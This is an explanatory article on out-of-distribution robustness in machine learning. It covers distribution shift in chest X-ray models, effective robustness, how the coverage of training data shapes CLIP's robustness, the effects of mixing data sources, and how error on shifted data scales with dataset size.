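# Why out-of-distribution robustness depends on data, and how to improve it where data is scarce

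## What out-of-distribution robustness is and which data it can lack

Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to perform well on data that differ from its training data. Developers usually test a model on examples held back from the same collection as the training data. A good score on such a test is weak evidence that the model will perform well on images from a different camera or on patients at a new hospital.

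In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They then tested it on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. They measured the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The network scored 0.802 on the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 0.717 on the NIH ones.

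Pooling the two hospitals' images also created a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings. The hospital strongly predicted the diagnosis, since 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones were. A second network could identify which hospital had produced an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. It used subtle traces as well as the metal tokens that technicians lay in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which often differ between hospitals.

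Zech and colleagues tested how a difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals affects a model. They used training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When 5% of patients in each half had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 at a third hospital system, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana, a drop that developers would have missed if they had tested only at the first two hospitals.

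### Forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. The forms of shift differ in which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) changes, where x is an input (the X-ray) and y is its label (pneumonia or not).

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for each input stays the same, as when a new scanner produces darker images of the same lungs. In label shift, the classes change in frequency but each looks the same as before. This happens when a model built on hospital inpatients is used in a clinic where pneumonia is rare. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so the same image would get a different label. For example, the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present if a radiologist's report raised it as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the NIH labels.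 *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also counts it as concept shift when new classes appear that were not in the training data, such as when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown a fox. The proportions of groups can also change, as when a model trained mostly on adults is used in a clinic where most patients are children.

Moving a model to a new site usually combines these shifts. Mount Sinai and the NIH differed in their patients, the frequency of pneumonia and the labelling rule, and Zech and colleagues could not say how much each difference contributed. A shift can also occur within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set its training data came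 from and 0.67 on the other, whose collection ended eleven months later.

A domain is a source of data with its own conditions, such as one hospital, one camera or one style of image. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, give the idea a compact form. Each domain d has its own distribution P_d, and the training data are a mixture of domains with weights q_d:

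P_train = Σ_d q_d^train · P_d  and  P_test = Σ_d q_d^test · P_d

Researchers call the task domain generalisation when none of the test domains appear in the training data. When all of them appear but in different proportions, the task involves a shift in group proportions. The difference matters for data collection because a rare group still provides a few training examples, while an unseen domain provides none.

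### How training works

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the model f with the lowest average error on the pooled training examples:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i)

Here n is the number of examples and L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. When training and use share one distribution, this average approaches the true expected error as n grows, which is the justification for ERM. Under a shift, as Tamang and colleagues explain, the training average no longer reflects the expected error in use. More examples from the same source then only give a more exact estimate of the error on the training distribution. ERM also does not favor the lung over the metal token if both predict the label.

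Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is nevertheless hard to beat. PACS is a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches that tests a model on a style absent from its training. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM averaged 83.8% accuracy on PACS, while invariant risk minimisation, which is designed to keep only the patterns that hold in every training domain, averaged 81.1%. The best method in the comparison reached 87.3%.

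Many models are first pre-trained on a large general dataset, then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller dataset for the task at hand. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*, pre-trained a model on 224,316 X-rays of adults and fine-tuned it on 4,172 of children. The model was meant for children, but there were too few X-rays of children to train it on those alone.

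Pre-training does not require labels. In self-supervised learning, the model learns by predicting a hidden part of an example or by matching two altered views of the same picture. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures from the web, uses a related method with captions. According to *CLIP*, the OpenAI post that introduced it, the model was trained to pick out which of 32,768 text snippets belonged to a given image. No one had to label the images for this purpose, whereas ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, took more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images. CLIP can classify a picture without fine-tuning by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet lowers its robustness, though a good part remains.

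### Measuring robustness

The plainest measure is accuracy on the shifted data, or the drop from ordinary accuracy. Both can mislead, since the new test may simply be harder. The Mount Sinai model lost 0.085 of AUC at the NIH, but a model that Zech and colleagues trained on the NIH's own X-rays reached only 0.750 there. Against that local standard the visiting model fell short by 0.033. Much of the raw drop may therefore come from NIH images that are harder to classify or carry noisier labels. (The NIH had just 1,353 X-rays labelled with pneumonia, so a better-supplied local model might have widened the gap again.)

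An average can also hide a group on which the model fails. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. In one WILDS dataset, a model identifies land use from satellite images. Koh and colleagues report 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and a worst-group accuracy of 32.8% for Africa, which has far fewer images in the dataset.

Comparing two models raises another difficulty, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate with a pair of imaginary classifiers. One falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted test, the other from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, yet it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. Its advantage may come entirely from being the better classifier in general. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues define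 effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict:

effective robustness of f = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

The function β is a baseline curve fitted to the results of many standard models. A model on the curve has zero effective robustness, however accurate it is.

The usual example comes from ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with photographs from the same website and a similar period, and the same instructions to the labellers. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to a decade of tuning models to the old test, because the ranking of models barely changed and the more accurate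 ones tended to lose less. People do about equally well on both sets.

The models lay close to a straight line:

accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2 points

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report that accuracy drops by 12 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 for most ImageNet models, but by 6 for CLIP. They attribute the difference to the variety of CLIP's training images. A typical model with 75% on ImageNet should therefore score about 63% on ImageNetV2, while a CLIP model with the same ImageNet score would get 69%. The CLIP model's effective robustness is the gap between those two ImageNetV2 scores, about 6 points.

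A change to training can raise effective robustness while making the model worse on both tests, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much the change alters accuracy on shifted data. On one test of small changes between video frames, models hardened against deliberate tampering had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the hardening lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models, a common design, on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

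The result also depends on which test counts as ordinary. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ordinary test was drawn from YFCC. Controlling for both tests at once shrank the advantage of CLIP-like models. CLIP's 6 points are therefore best read as a comparison with models trained on ImageNet, using an ordinary test that suits those models.

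### Five scarcities

"Too little data" can mean at least five things: too few examples, labels, domains, members of a rare group, or real cases for testing. The WILDS tumour dataset has 455,954 tissue image patches from only 5 hospitals, while its wheat dataset has 6,515 images from 47 photographic sessions. The wheat dataset is far smaller but may well have better coverage, meaning that it represents a wider range of conditions. Zech and colleagues had 42,396 X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 405 hand-labelled reports, which they used to train a text classifier to label the rest. Their Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the Mount Sinai model's AUC there was 0.756, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.674 to 0.838. The lack of a significant drop from its AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai is therefore weak evidence that the model generalised well.

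To illustrate the separation, suppose two hospitals hold 500,000 chest X-rays, of which 4,000 have labels. Forty show children with pneumonia. Another 15 pneumonia cases, from an outside hospital, are used for testing. The table shows the results of five ways of adding data, each applied to the original set.

| Step | Training X-rays | Labelled | Hospitals in training | Children with pneumonia | Outside test cases |
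|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 500,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 40 | 15 |
| Collect 500,000 more at the same hospitals | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 80 | 15 |
| Label every X-ray | 500,000 | 500,000 | 2 | 40 | 15 |
| Add 100 unlabelled X-rays of adults from each of 20 new hospitals | 502,000 | 4,000 | 22 | 40 | 15 |
| Add 1,000 labelled X-rays of children with pneumonia from one hospital's children's ward | 501,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 1,040 | 15 |
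| Reserve 500 more outside pneumonia cases for testing | 500,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 40 | 515 |

Doubling the archive is probably the most expensive step in the table, yet it adds no new hospitals and only 40 more sick children. Adding the 20 new hospitals enlarges the archive by less than half a percent but multiplies the number of domains by eleven. If a model finds 12 of the 15 outside cases, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 96%, and adding training data will not narrow it.

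Adding X-rays to fix one problem can create another. If the 1,000 added X-rays all come from a single ward with its own scanner, and none are of healthy children, the traces that scanner leaves in the images will have a spurious correlation with pneumonia. And once an outside hospital's X-rays are used for training, testing the model there no longer measures how well it works at an unfamiliar hospital.

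Methods for improving OOD robustness need the kinds of data in different columns of this table. Broad pre-training needs varied data but can do without careful labels. A method that looks for patterns common to all domains needs data from several domains, usually with a record of which domain each example came from. A team with half a million X-rays may have plenty of the data one method needs and almost none of what another needs, so it is worth checking which shortage limits which method before collecting more.

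## Coverage and size in large-scale pre-training

Larger web collections usually have both more examples and broader coverage, so it is hard to tell which improves robustness. The answer matters most where data are scarce, because a team that cannot collect hundreds of millions of images may still be able to collect a few thousand from well-chosen sources. Much of the evidence comes from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images that were also far more varied than the 1.2 million ImageNet images used to train most earlier models.

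### How CLIP works and why its robustness was a surprise

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, and training adjusts both networks until the vector of a picture points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption. For a batch of N pairs, let s_ij be the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The loss for picture i is

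L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where τ is a scaling constant and the sum runs over all N captions. The loss is small when the picture is much more similar to its own caption than to the other N − 1. CLIP applies the same loss in the other direction, from each caption to all the pictures. Researchers call this a contrastive loss. The other captions in the batch serve as the wrong answers, in place of a fixed list of classes.

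Before CLIP, years of research on training algorithms had produced no method that raised effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. CLIP raised it on both, and on several other tests. But CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways, so the result did not show which difference was responsible. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the distribution of the training images, the use of captions during training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

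### Testing the five candidates

Fang and colleagues ruled out dataset size as the explanation without running a new experiment. Taori and colleagues, among others, had already shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged. The model does worse on both the ordinary and the shifted test, but stays on the same line relating the two accuracies.

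To test the effect of captions, the team needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet images came from Flickr, so the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them to create ImageNet-Captions. They trained one model on the images and captions, as in CLIP, and another with the same image network on the same images and their class labels. The two kinds of model had roughly the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption model from OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

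A second experiment removed most of the language from training on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs on which CLIP-style training produces robust models. The team pre-trained a network on 14.8 million YFCC images without any text, using self-supervised learning. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the YFCC images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

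The last two candidates, prompts and contrastive training, explained little. In more than a hundred trials with different prompts, any gain in effective robustness came with a loss of accuracy, and the team reproduced the same trade-off by mixing random guesses into the model's answers. Other contrastive methods, trained only on ImageNet images, showed little or no effective robustness. The remaining candidate was the distribution of the training images.

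The evidence against captions as a source of robustness is somewhat weaker than the evidence against size. The best model the team trained from scratch on the recovered captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so the comparison assumes that the lines continue to higher accuracies. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of image styles. Both became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP remained more robust, which suggests that the captions or the loss also contribute.

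The finding also leaves open which property of the distribution helps. Training on a wide variety of photographs might give a model features that carry over to sketches. Or the web collection might contain sketches, in which case a sketch test is not out of distribution for CLIP.

### Removing the drawings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated these two explanations by training CLIP on a web-scale collection with the drawings removed. The researchers started from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed near-duplicates, leaving about 200 million images. They divided these into natural images, which keep fine texture; renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture; and ambiguous cases, such as collages.

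The team labelled 19,000 of the web images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers for the two domains. The classifiers had to be strict, because even a small share of missed drawings would spoil the experiment. The team set each threshold so that 98% of the images accepted on a validation set were correctly classified, and discarded all doubtful images. This left 57 million images in LAION-Natural and 16 million in LAION-Rendition. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the web collection and at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

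Earlier work did not rule out the possibility that CLIP owed its robustness to familiar test material. CLIP still did well after researchers removed the training images most similar to the test images, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. These included millions of drawings that were not near-copies of the test sketches.

Several of the standard rendition tests contained photographs, and some photograph tests contained renditions, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cleaned the tests with the same classifiers. They then trained the same CLIP design from scratch on four sets of about 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

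| Training set, about 57 million images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural training images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The number of training images, the captions, the loss and the network all stayed the same. Only the training set's coverage of the test domain changed, so its size cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

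Training on more natural images did not make up for the missing domain at the sizes the team tested, from 4 million to 57 million images. At each size, they compared models trained on natural images with models trained on equally large random samples of the web collection. On most of the rendition tests, the natural-image models had about 0.4 times the accuracy of the random-sample models, and this ratio hardly changed with size. The ratio might change at several billion images, but these results give no reason to expect that.

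Modest coverage may also be enough. If the random sample's make-up matched the collection's, it contained an estimated 4.5 to 7.9 million clear renditions, yet it came within about a point of the set with 13 million. Its many ambiguous images may also have helped. Going from 13 to 16 million renditions added only 1.3 points.

### How much transfers to an uncovered domain

The model trained only on natural images still recognised 17.8% of renditions, far more than random guessing among hundreds of classes would. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to natural-image sets of different sizes, models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A large stock of photographs is therefore worth having for a team with few drawings, although each extra drawing improves accuracy on drawings much more than an extra photograph does.

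The best mixture of renditions and natural images is less certain, because the paper gives two different ranges. The text puts the ratio of renditions to natural images at 1:3 to 1:1, while the figure caption puts it at 1:1 to 3:1, so only an equal mixture lies in both ranges. Either way, the ratio is best for someone who cares equally about the two domains, and a developer whose users mostly submit photographs would want a different one.

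Kempf and colleagues measured transfer to a held-out style more directly. They added images in up to five styles (clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches) to a base set of mostly photographs, keeping the final training sets at comparable sizes. CLIP trained almost entirely on natural images identified 19.5% of the test sketches. Adding the other four styles but no sketches raised this to 30.1%, and also adding sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%. The other four styles alone therefore gave about 43% of the improvement that came from adding all five.

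Accuracy on the quick doodles, however, stayed poor no matter how many other styles the training set contained. Kempf and colleagues compared the models' internal workings across styles and found that the doodles shared few features with the rest, so the models had little to reuse.

Partial coverage of the test domain could even lower accuracy slightly. When the varied training set included sketches of some classes, accuracy on sketches of the remaining classes was 28.1%, compared with 30.1% with no sketches at all. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, namely that a sketch always belongs to one of the classes sketched in the training set. To check, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. The choice of classes made a difference of almost nine points, which could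 help someone with a limited budget for drawings decide what to have drawn. The shortcut is also an example of a bias that pre-training does not remove.

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyzes such shortcuts mathematically in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Two quantities are always equal in the training sequences but vary separately in the test sequences, so a rule based only on position can get every training example right and still fail on the test. The paper proves that the trained model avoids the positional rule once the training data are diverse enough by a specific measure. Below that level of diversity, perfect training accuracy does not show that the model has learned the general rule.

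### Mixing sources

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) trained CLIP models on each of six sources of captioned web images, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and found that no source gave the most robust models on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and Reddit the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, while on ImageNetV2 all six sources produced the same line.

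They then combined 7.5 million images from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION. The model trained on this mixture had effective robustness between that of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone, so it did not inherit the strengths of both. Doubling the mixture to 30 million images left effective robustness almost unchanged.

A simplified model in the same paper shows how this can happen. Suppose that a linear classifier has to separate two classes, and that the class averages differ along a direction θ in the training data, θ₁ in the ordinary test and θ₂ in the shifted test. With n training examples of d numbers each, both large, accuracy on test k approaches

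acc_k = Φ( cos(θ_k, θ) · ρ_k · ρ · √(n/d) / ξ )

Here ρ_k and ρ measure how strong the signal is relative to the noise in the test and training data, ξ measures the randomness that the training algorithm adds, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Dividing the two accuracies, after undoing Φ, gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) / Φ⁻¹(acc₁) = cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂ / ( cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁ )

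More data from the same source raises both accuracies but cannot change the ratio between them, because that ratio depends on how well the training direction matches the two tests, not on the number of examples n.

Suppose the ratio is 0.5. A model that scores 84% on the ordinary test then scores 69% on the shifted one. Quadrupling the training data doubles the number inside Φ, which raises the scores to 98% and 84%. A source that better matches the shifted test, with a ratio of 0.8, would instead raise the shifted score to 79% and leave the ordinary score at 84%. More data therefore still greatly improves accuracy on shifted data (error often falls roughly as a power law in the number of examples), but it does so by improving general accuracy. Pooling two sources gives a weighted average of their directions, so the new ratio falls between the old ones.

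The result for mixtures is consistent with the LAION experiment, where mixing photographs with drawings was the best choice because the score counted both domains. For a single known test, the best-matched source works best alone, and adding other data dilutes its benefit. A developer who does not know what shift to expect still has a reason to mix sources, because any single source could turn out to be the wrong one.

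Nguyen and colleagues also trained one model on each source separately and averaged the models' outputs. The average fell on the same line as a single model trained on the pooled data. A team can therefore estimate how a new source would affect effective robustness without retraining on the combined data.

### What a small budget can buy

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) makes the most encouraging claim for teams with less data. It reports that a ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labelled images was comparable in accuracy and robustness to a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images. Robustness here is plain average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet, restricted to 100 classes.

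Their training dataset, JANuS, combines pictures of those classes from ImageNet, OpenImages (another labelled collection), LAION and YFCC. The table shows several of their ResNet-50 models, all trained from scratch, with approximate image counts.

| Training data | Images | Ordinary test | Shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| The same plus OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4% | 51.1% |
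| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| JANuS with more YFCC images | 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet, about 21,000 classes, plus the 1,000-class set | 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that adding more data is the most reliable way to improve robustness. Coverage could also explain their results, because the runs that gained the most robustness also drew on more sources. At 1.2 million images, JANuS beat ImageNet by 15 points on the shifted tests while scoring lower on the ordinary one, and the 12-million-image set also fell far behind JANuS. But the ImageNet run spread its pictures over 1,000 classes, so only about a tenth of them showed the objects in the test. JANuS may have done better because it covered more kinds of source, or because it had more pictures of the tested objects.

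The small model matches CLIP only within narrow limits. It can choose among only 100 classes, whereas CLIP can attempt any class that a user describes in words. For two of the four shifted tests, the team could score only 35 classes. They also evaluated each model every 32 passes through the data and reported its best average on the shifted tests. This overstates the performance a developer could expect under an unknown shift, because the developer could not use the test results to decide when to stop training.

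Labeling also took work. Team members checked individual pictures to add more than 50,000 to the ImageNet portion, though the LAION and YFCC portions were labeled by automatically matching class names to text. At 2.4 million images, the dataset still averages 24,000 per class. Feuer and colleagues' example of a field with limited data is a medical collection of about 320,000 images, less than a seventh as many. Their result shows that a narrow task does not need 400 million images, but not what happens with a few thousand.

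They did find that the choice of network matters at this scale. On the smallest training set, a vision transformer of similar size averaged 25.6% on the shifted tests, compared with 42.4% for the ResNet-50. Factors other than training data also matter in larger comparisons. Among models trained on ImageNet alone, the older VGG-16 scored 25% on sketches, while the newer VOLO-D5 scored 55%. Feuer and colleagues warn that some recent designs do not fall on the straight lines that Taori and colleagues described, even with the training data held fixed, which weakens any argument that treats those lines as a law.

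### Tests on language models and robots

Language models that use tools offer a newer test of the same question. These models answer requests by calling programs such as a web search or a medical database, and once deployed, they may encounter tools that were absent from their training. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on tasks that another language model had written from the results of real tool calls. In one experiment, it kept the number of training examples at 12,000 and widened the range of domains from finance alone to four, adding medicine, biology and academic research. In others, it kept the range of domains fixed and increased the number of examples to 48,000.

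The table averages the ten scores they report from nine outside benchmarks, in percent.

| Training tasks | 12,000 examples | 48,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and browsing (2 tools) | 21.5 | 22.7 |
| Finance (174 tools) | 21.9 | 27.0 |
| Four domains (373 tools) | 29.9 | 31.8 |

Going from one domain to four gained 8 points with no extra examples. Quadrupling the finance examples gained 5, and quadrupling the search examples gained about 1. The 12,000 examples from four domains beat 48,000 from finance alone.

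The comparison probably understates the benefit of size. Every run lasted 300 training steps at a stated batch size of 64. If that counts individual examples, each run used 19,200 examples, and the larger runs used at most half of their data. The added domains also brought the training closer to some of the tests, one of which is medical, but that overlap explains little of the gain. When Chen and colleagues added medicine, the score on the medical benchmark rose by 4.8 points, while the score on GAIA, a test of general research questions, rose by 13.5. More finance examples eventually raised the GAIA score by a similar amount, so on that benchmark size could partly substitute for breadth.

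*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a more even result for language models that learn to describe, in words, the internal activity of other language models. At 400,000 training examples, a mixture with an additional type of task did better on most measures than a narrower one. The full mixture of a million examples did best overall.

Studies of physical systems differ on which kinds of variety help. *EgoVerse* (2026) recorded people folding clothes and placing cups on saucers, with 16 demonstrators and 16 scenes, and varied the mix within fixed data budgets. Adding scenes improved results most reliably across the two tasks. The study measured error in predicting movements from recordings, which may not closely track a robot's success rate. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026), a driving model trained on a mixture of 63,000 scenarios from two datasets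 predicted scenes from one of them better than a model trained on 63,000 scenarios from the other alone. The mixture included data from the test's own source, so this is a benefit of covering the test domain, as with CLIP and renditions.

As a counterexample, *MESA* (2026) added ten demonstrations of each of 736 extra tasks to the training data of two robot-control models, with computation held fixed, and neither model improved consistently. One model's success rate did rise from 42.2% to 54.4% on one group of tests. The extra tasks used the same actions as the original ones with different objects, so they added only one kind of variety. Because computation was fixed, they also left less training time for the original tasks. By contrast, the model with better pre-training did better with 10 demonstrations per task than the other did with 100.

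The number of domains in a dataset is therefore a poor measure of its coverage. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from a 17-domain version of the Pile, a standard text collection for training language models. A small model trained only on general web text, which made up 41% of the collection, outperformed one trained with a leading method for choosing among all 17 domains. A single domain of web pages may well span more topics and styles than several specialised domains combined.

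Su and colleagues propose judging data by how much learnable structure it contains, a quantity they call epiplexity. They estimate it by summing, over all of training, the model's loss on each piece of text when it first appears minus the final model's loss on the same piece. Repetitive text, which the model learns almost at once, and random noise, which it never learns, both score low. Across five domains of the Pile, the estimate had a correlation of 0.88 with average performance on other tasks, though five domains are a small sample. On a different collection with 30 domains, using the estimate to select training text raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's average score from 42.2% to 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the earlier method.

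## How fast error on shifted data falls as training data grows

Training on more examples from the same source moves a model along the line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy, so its error on shifted data falls but its effective robustness does not change. A team with little data needs to know how far a given number of new examples will move its model along that line.

### Moving along the line

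Taori and colleagues found that shrinking ImageNet by factors of 2 to 32, or keeping only 500, 250 or 125 of its 1,000 classes, left models on the same line relating accuracy on the standard test set to accuracy on shifted data. They caution that the pattern might differ for datasets larger than ImageNet.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the result in a study of more than 3,000 models. They trained some of these on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Models trained on 1% to 80% of the full set all fell close to one line (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). Longer training also moved models along the line.

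The lines are straightest after converting each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, as in Nguyen and colleagues' simplified model of mixed sources. Miller and colleagues derive a similar relation for a shift that multiplies the distance between two class averages by α and the scatter of examples around them by γ, and also pushes the averages in a random direction. For a linear classifier on data with many dimensions,

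Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ordinary)

If the slope α/γ is 0.7, as in one of their simulations, a model with 90% accuracy on ordinary data has 81.5% accuracy on shifted data, and a model with 99% has 94.8%. Between those two models, ordinary error falls tenfold, while shifted error falls only about 3.6-fold, from 18.5% to 5.2%. But accuracy rises by more percentage points on shifted data (13 against 9), so which test benefits more from extra data can depend on the measure.

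The derivation assumes that the random direction is independent of the trained classifier. This assumption fails when the pre-training data contain information about the shift, which can put a model above the line, as CLIP's broad pre-training data did.

### What it costs to halve the excess loss

Researchers often describe the effect of dataset size with a power law:

L(D) = E + B · D^(−β)

Here L is the loss on a test, D is the number of training examples, and E is the floor that L approaches as more examples of the same kind are added. The excess loss is B · D^(−β). Halving it requires a dataset of size D′ with D′^(−β) = ½ · D^(−β), so D′ = 2^(1/β) · D. D can also count domains, such as the rooms in which a robot trains, but β then has a different meaning.

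Suppose a team has 5,000 X-rays that a radiologist labelled at 30 an hour, and a working year has 1,700 hours. The table shows how many labelled X-rays the team would need to halve its excess loss.

| β | Growth in data | X-rays needed | Radiologist's time in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 20,000 | 5 months |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 50,000 | 1 year |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 160,000 | 3 years |
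| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 5.1 million | 100 years |

At β = 0.3, the team could reach its goal by hiring another radiologist for a year. At β = 0.1, no realistic labelling budget would be enough, so the team would do better to look for a different kind of data or training. Halving the excess loss cuts the total loss by less than half unless the floor is zero. For example, with a loss of 0.30 and a floor of 0.20, it only brings the loss down to 0.25.

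### Heart recordings with and without labels

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, measured how these exponents depend on the training method. They pre-trained more than 120 models, with 20,000 to 200 million parameters, on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The full dataset had 2.3 million ECGs from 1.6 million patients, labeled for six disorders of rhythm and conduction. The team varied the amount of data by using between 0.001% and 90% of the patients.

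They compared a ResNet, which builds up from local patterns in the signal, with a transformer. The supervised version of each learned to predict the six labels. In the self-supervised versions, which used no labels, the ResNet learned to match neighbouring segments of the same patient's recording, and the transformer learned to fill in hidden heartbeats.

The eleven outside tests came from five other collections. Some tests involved predicting diagnoses similar to the training labels, and others involved predicting structural heart disease, admission to intensive care, death or the patient's sex. For each test, Li and colleagues froze the pre-trained network and trained a linear classifier on top of it, using labelled recordings from the test's collection. One arrhythmia collection supplied about 5,500 recordings for this step.

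The study therefore measures how well pre-trained features transfer to a new labelled task more than it measures robustness without such labels. A hospital without labelled recordings of its own should not expect the same results. The reported losses also make the models look somewhat better than they are, because the team took each model's best result across its training steps.

On the outside tests, the average data exponent was 16 times larger with self-supervised than with supervised training for transformers, and 4 times larger for ResNets. For structural heart disease, the transformer's exponent was 0.366 with self-supervised training and 0.004 with supervised training. Halving the excess loss would take about seven times as many recordings at 0.366, and more than anyone could collect at 0.004. The 0.004 may be unreliable, because the paper lists identical losses for the two supervised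 networks at four of the six data sizes on this test. Self-supervised pre-training also needed no expert labels, so each additional recording would cost less.

However, a larger exponent does not guarantee a lower loss. The table gives the ResNets' losses on two of the outside tests. Guessing gives a loss of about 0.69 for predicting sex.

| Pre-training recordings | Arrhythmia, supervised | Arrhythmia, self-supervised | Sex, supervised | Sex, self-supervised |
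|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 99 | 0.331 | 0.293 | 0.686 | 0.626 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.637 | 0.567 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.178 | 0.225 | 0.637 | 0.552 |
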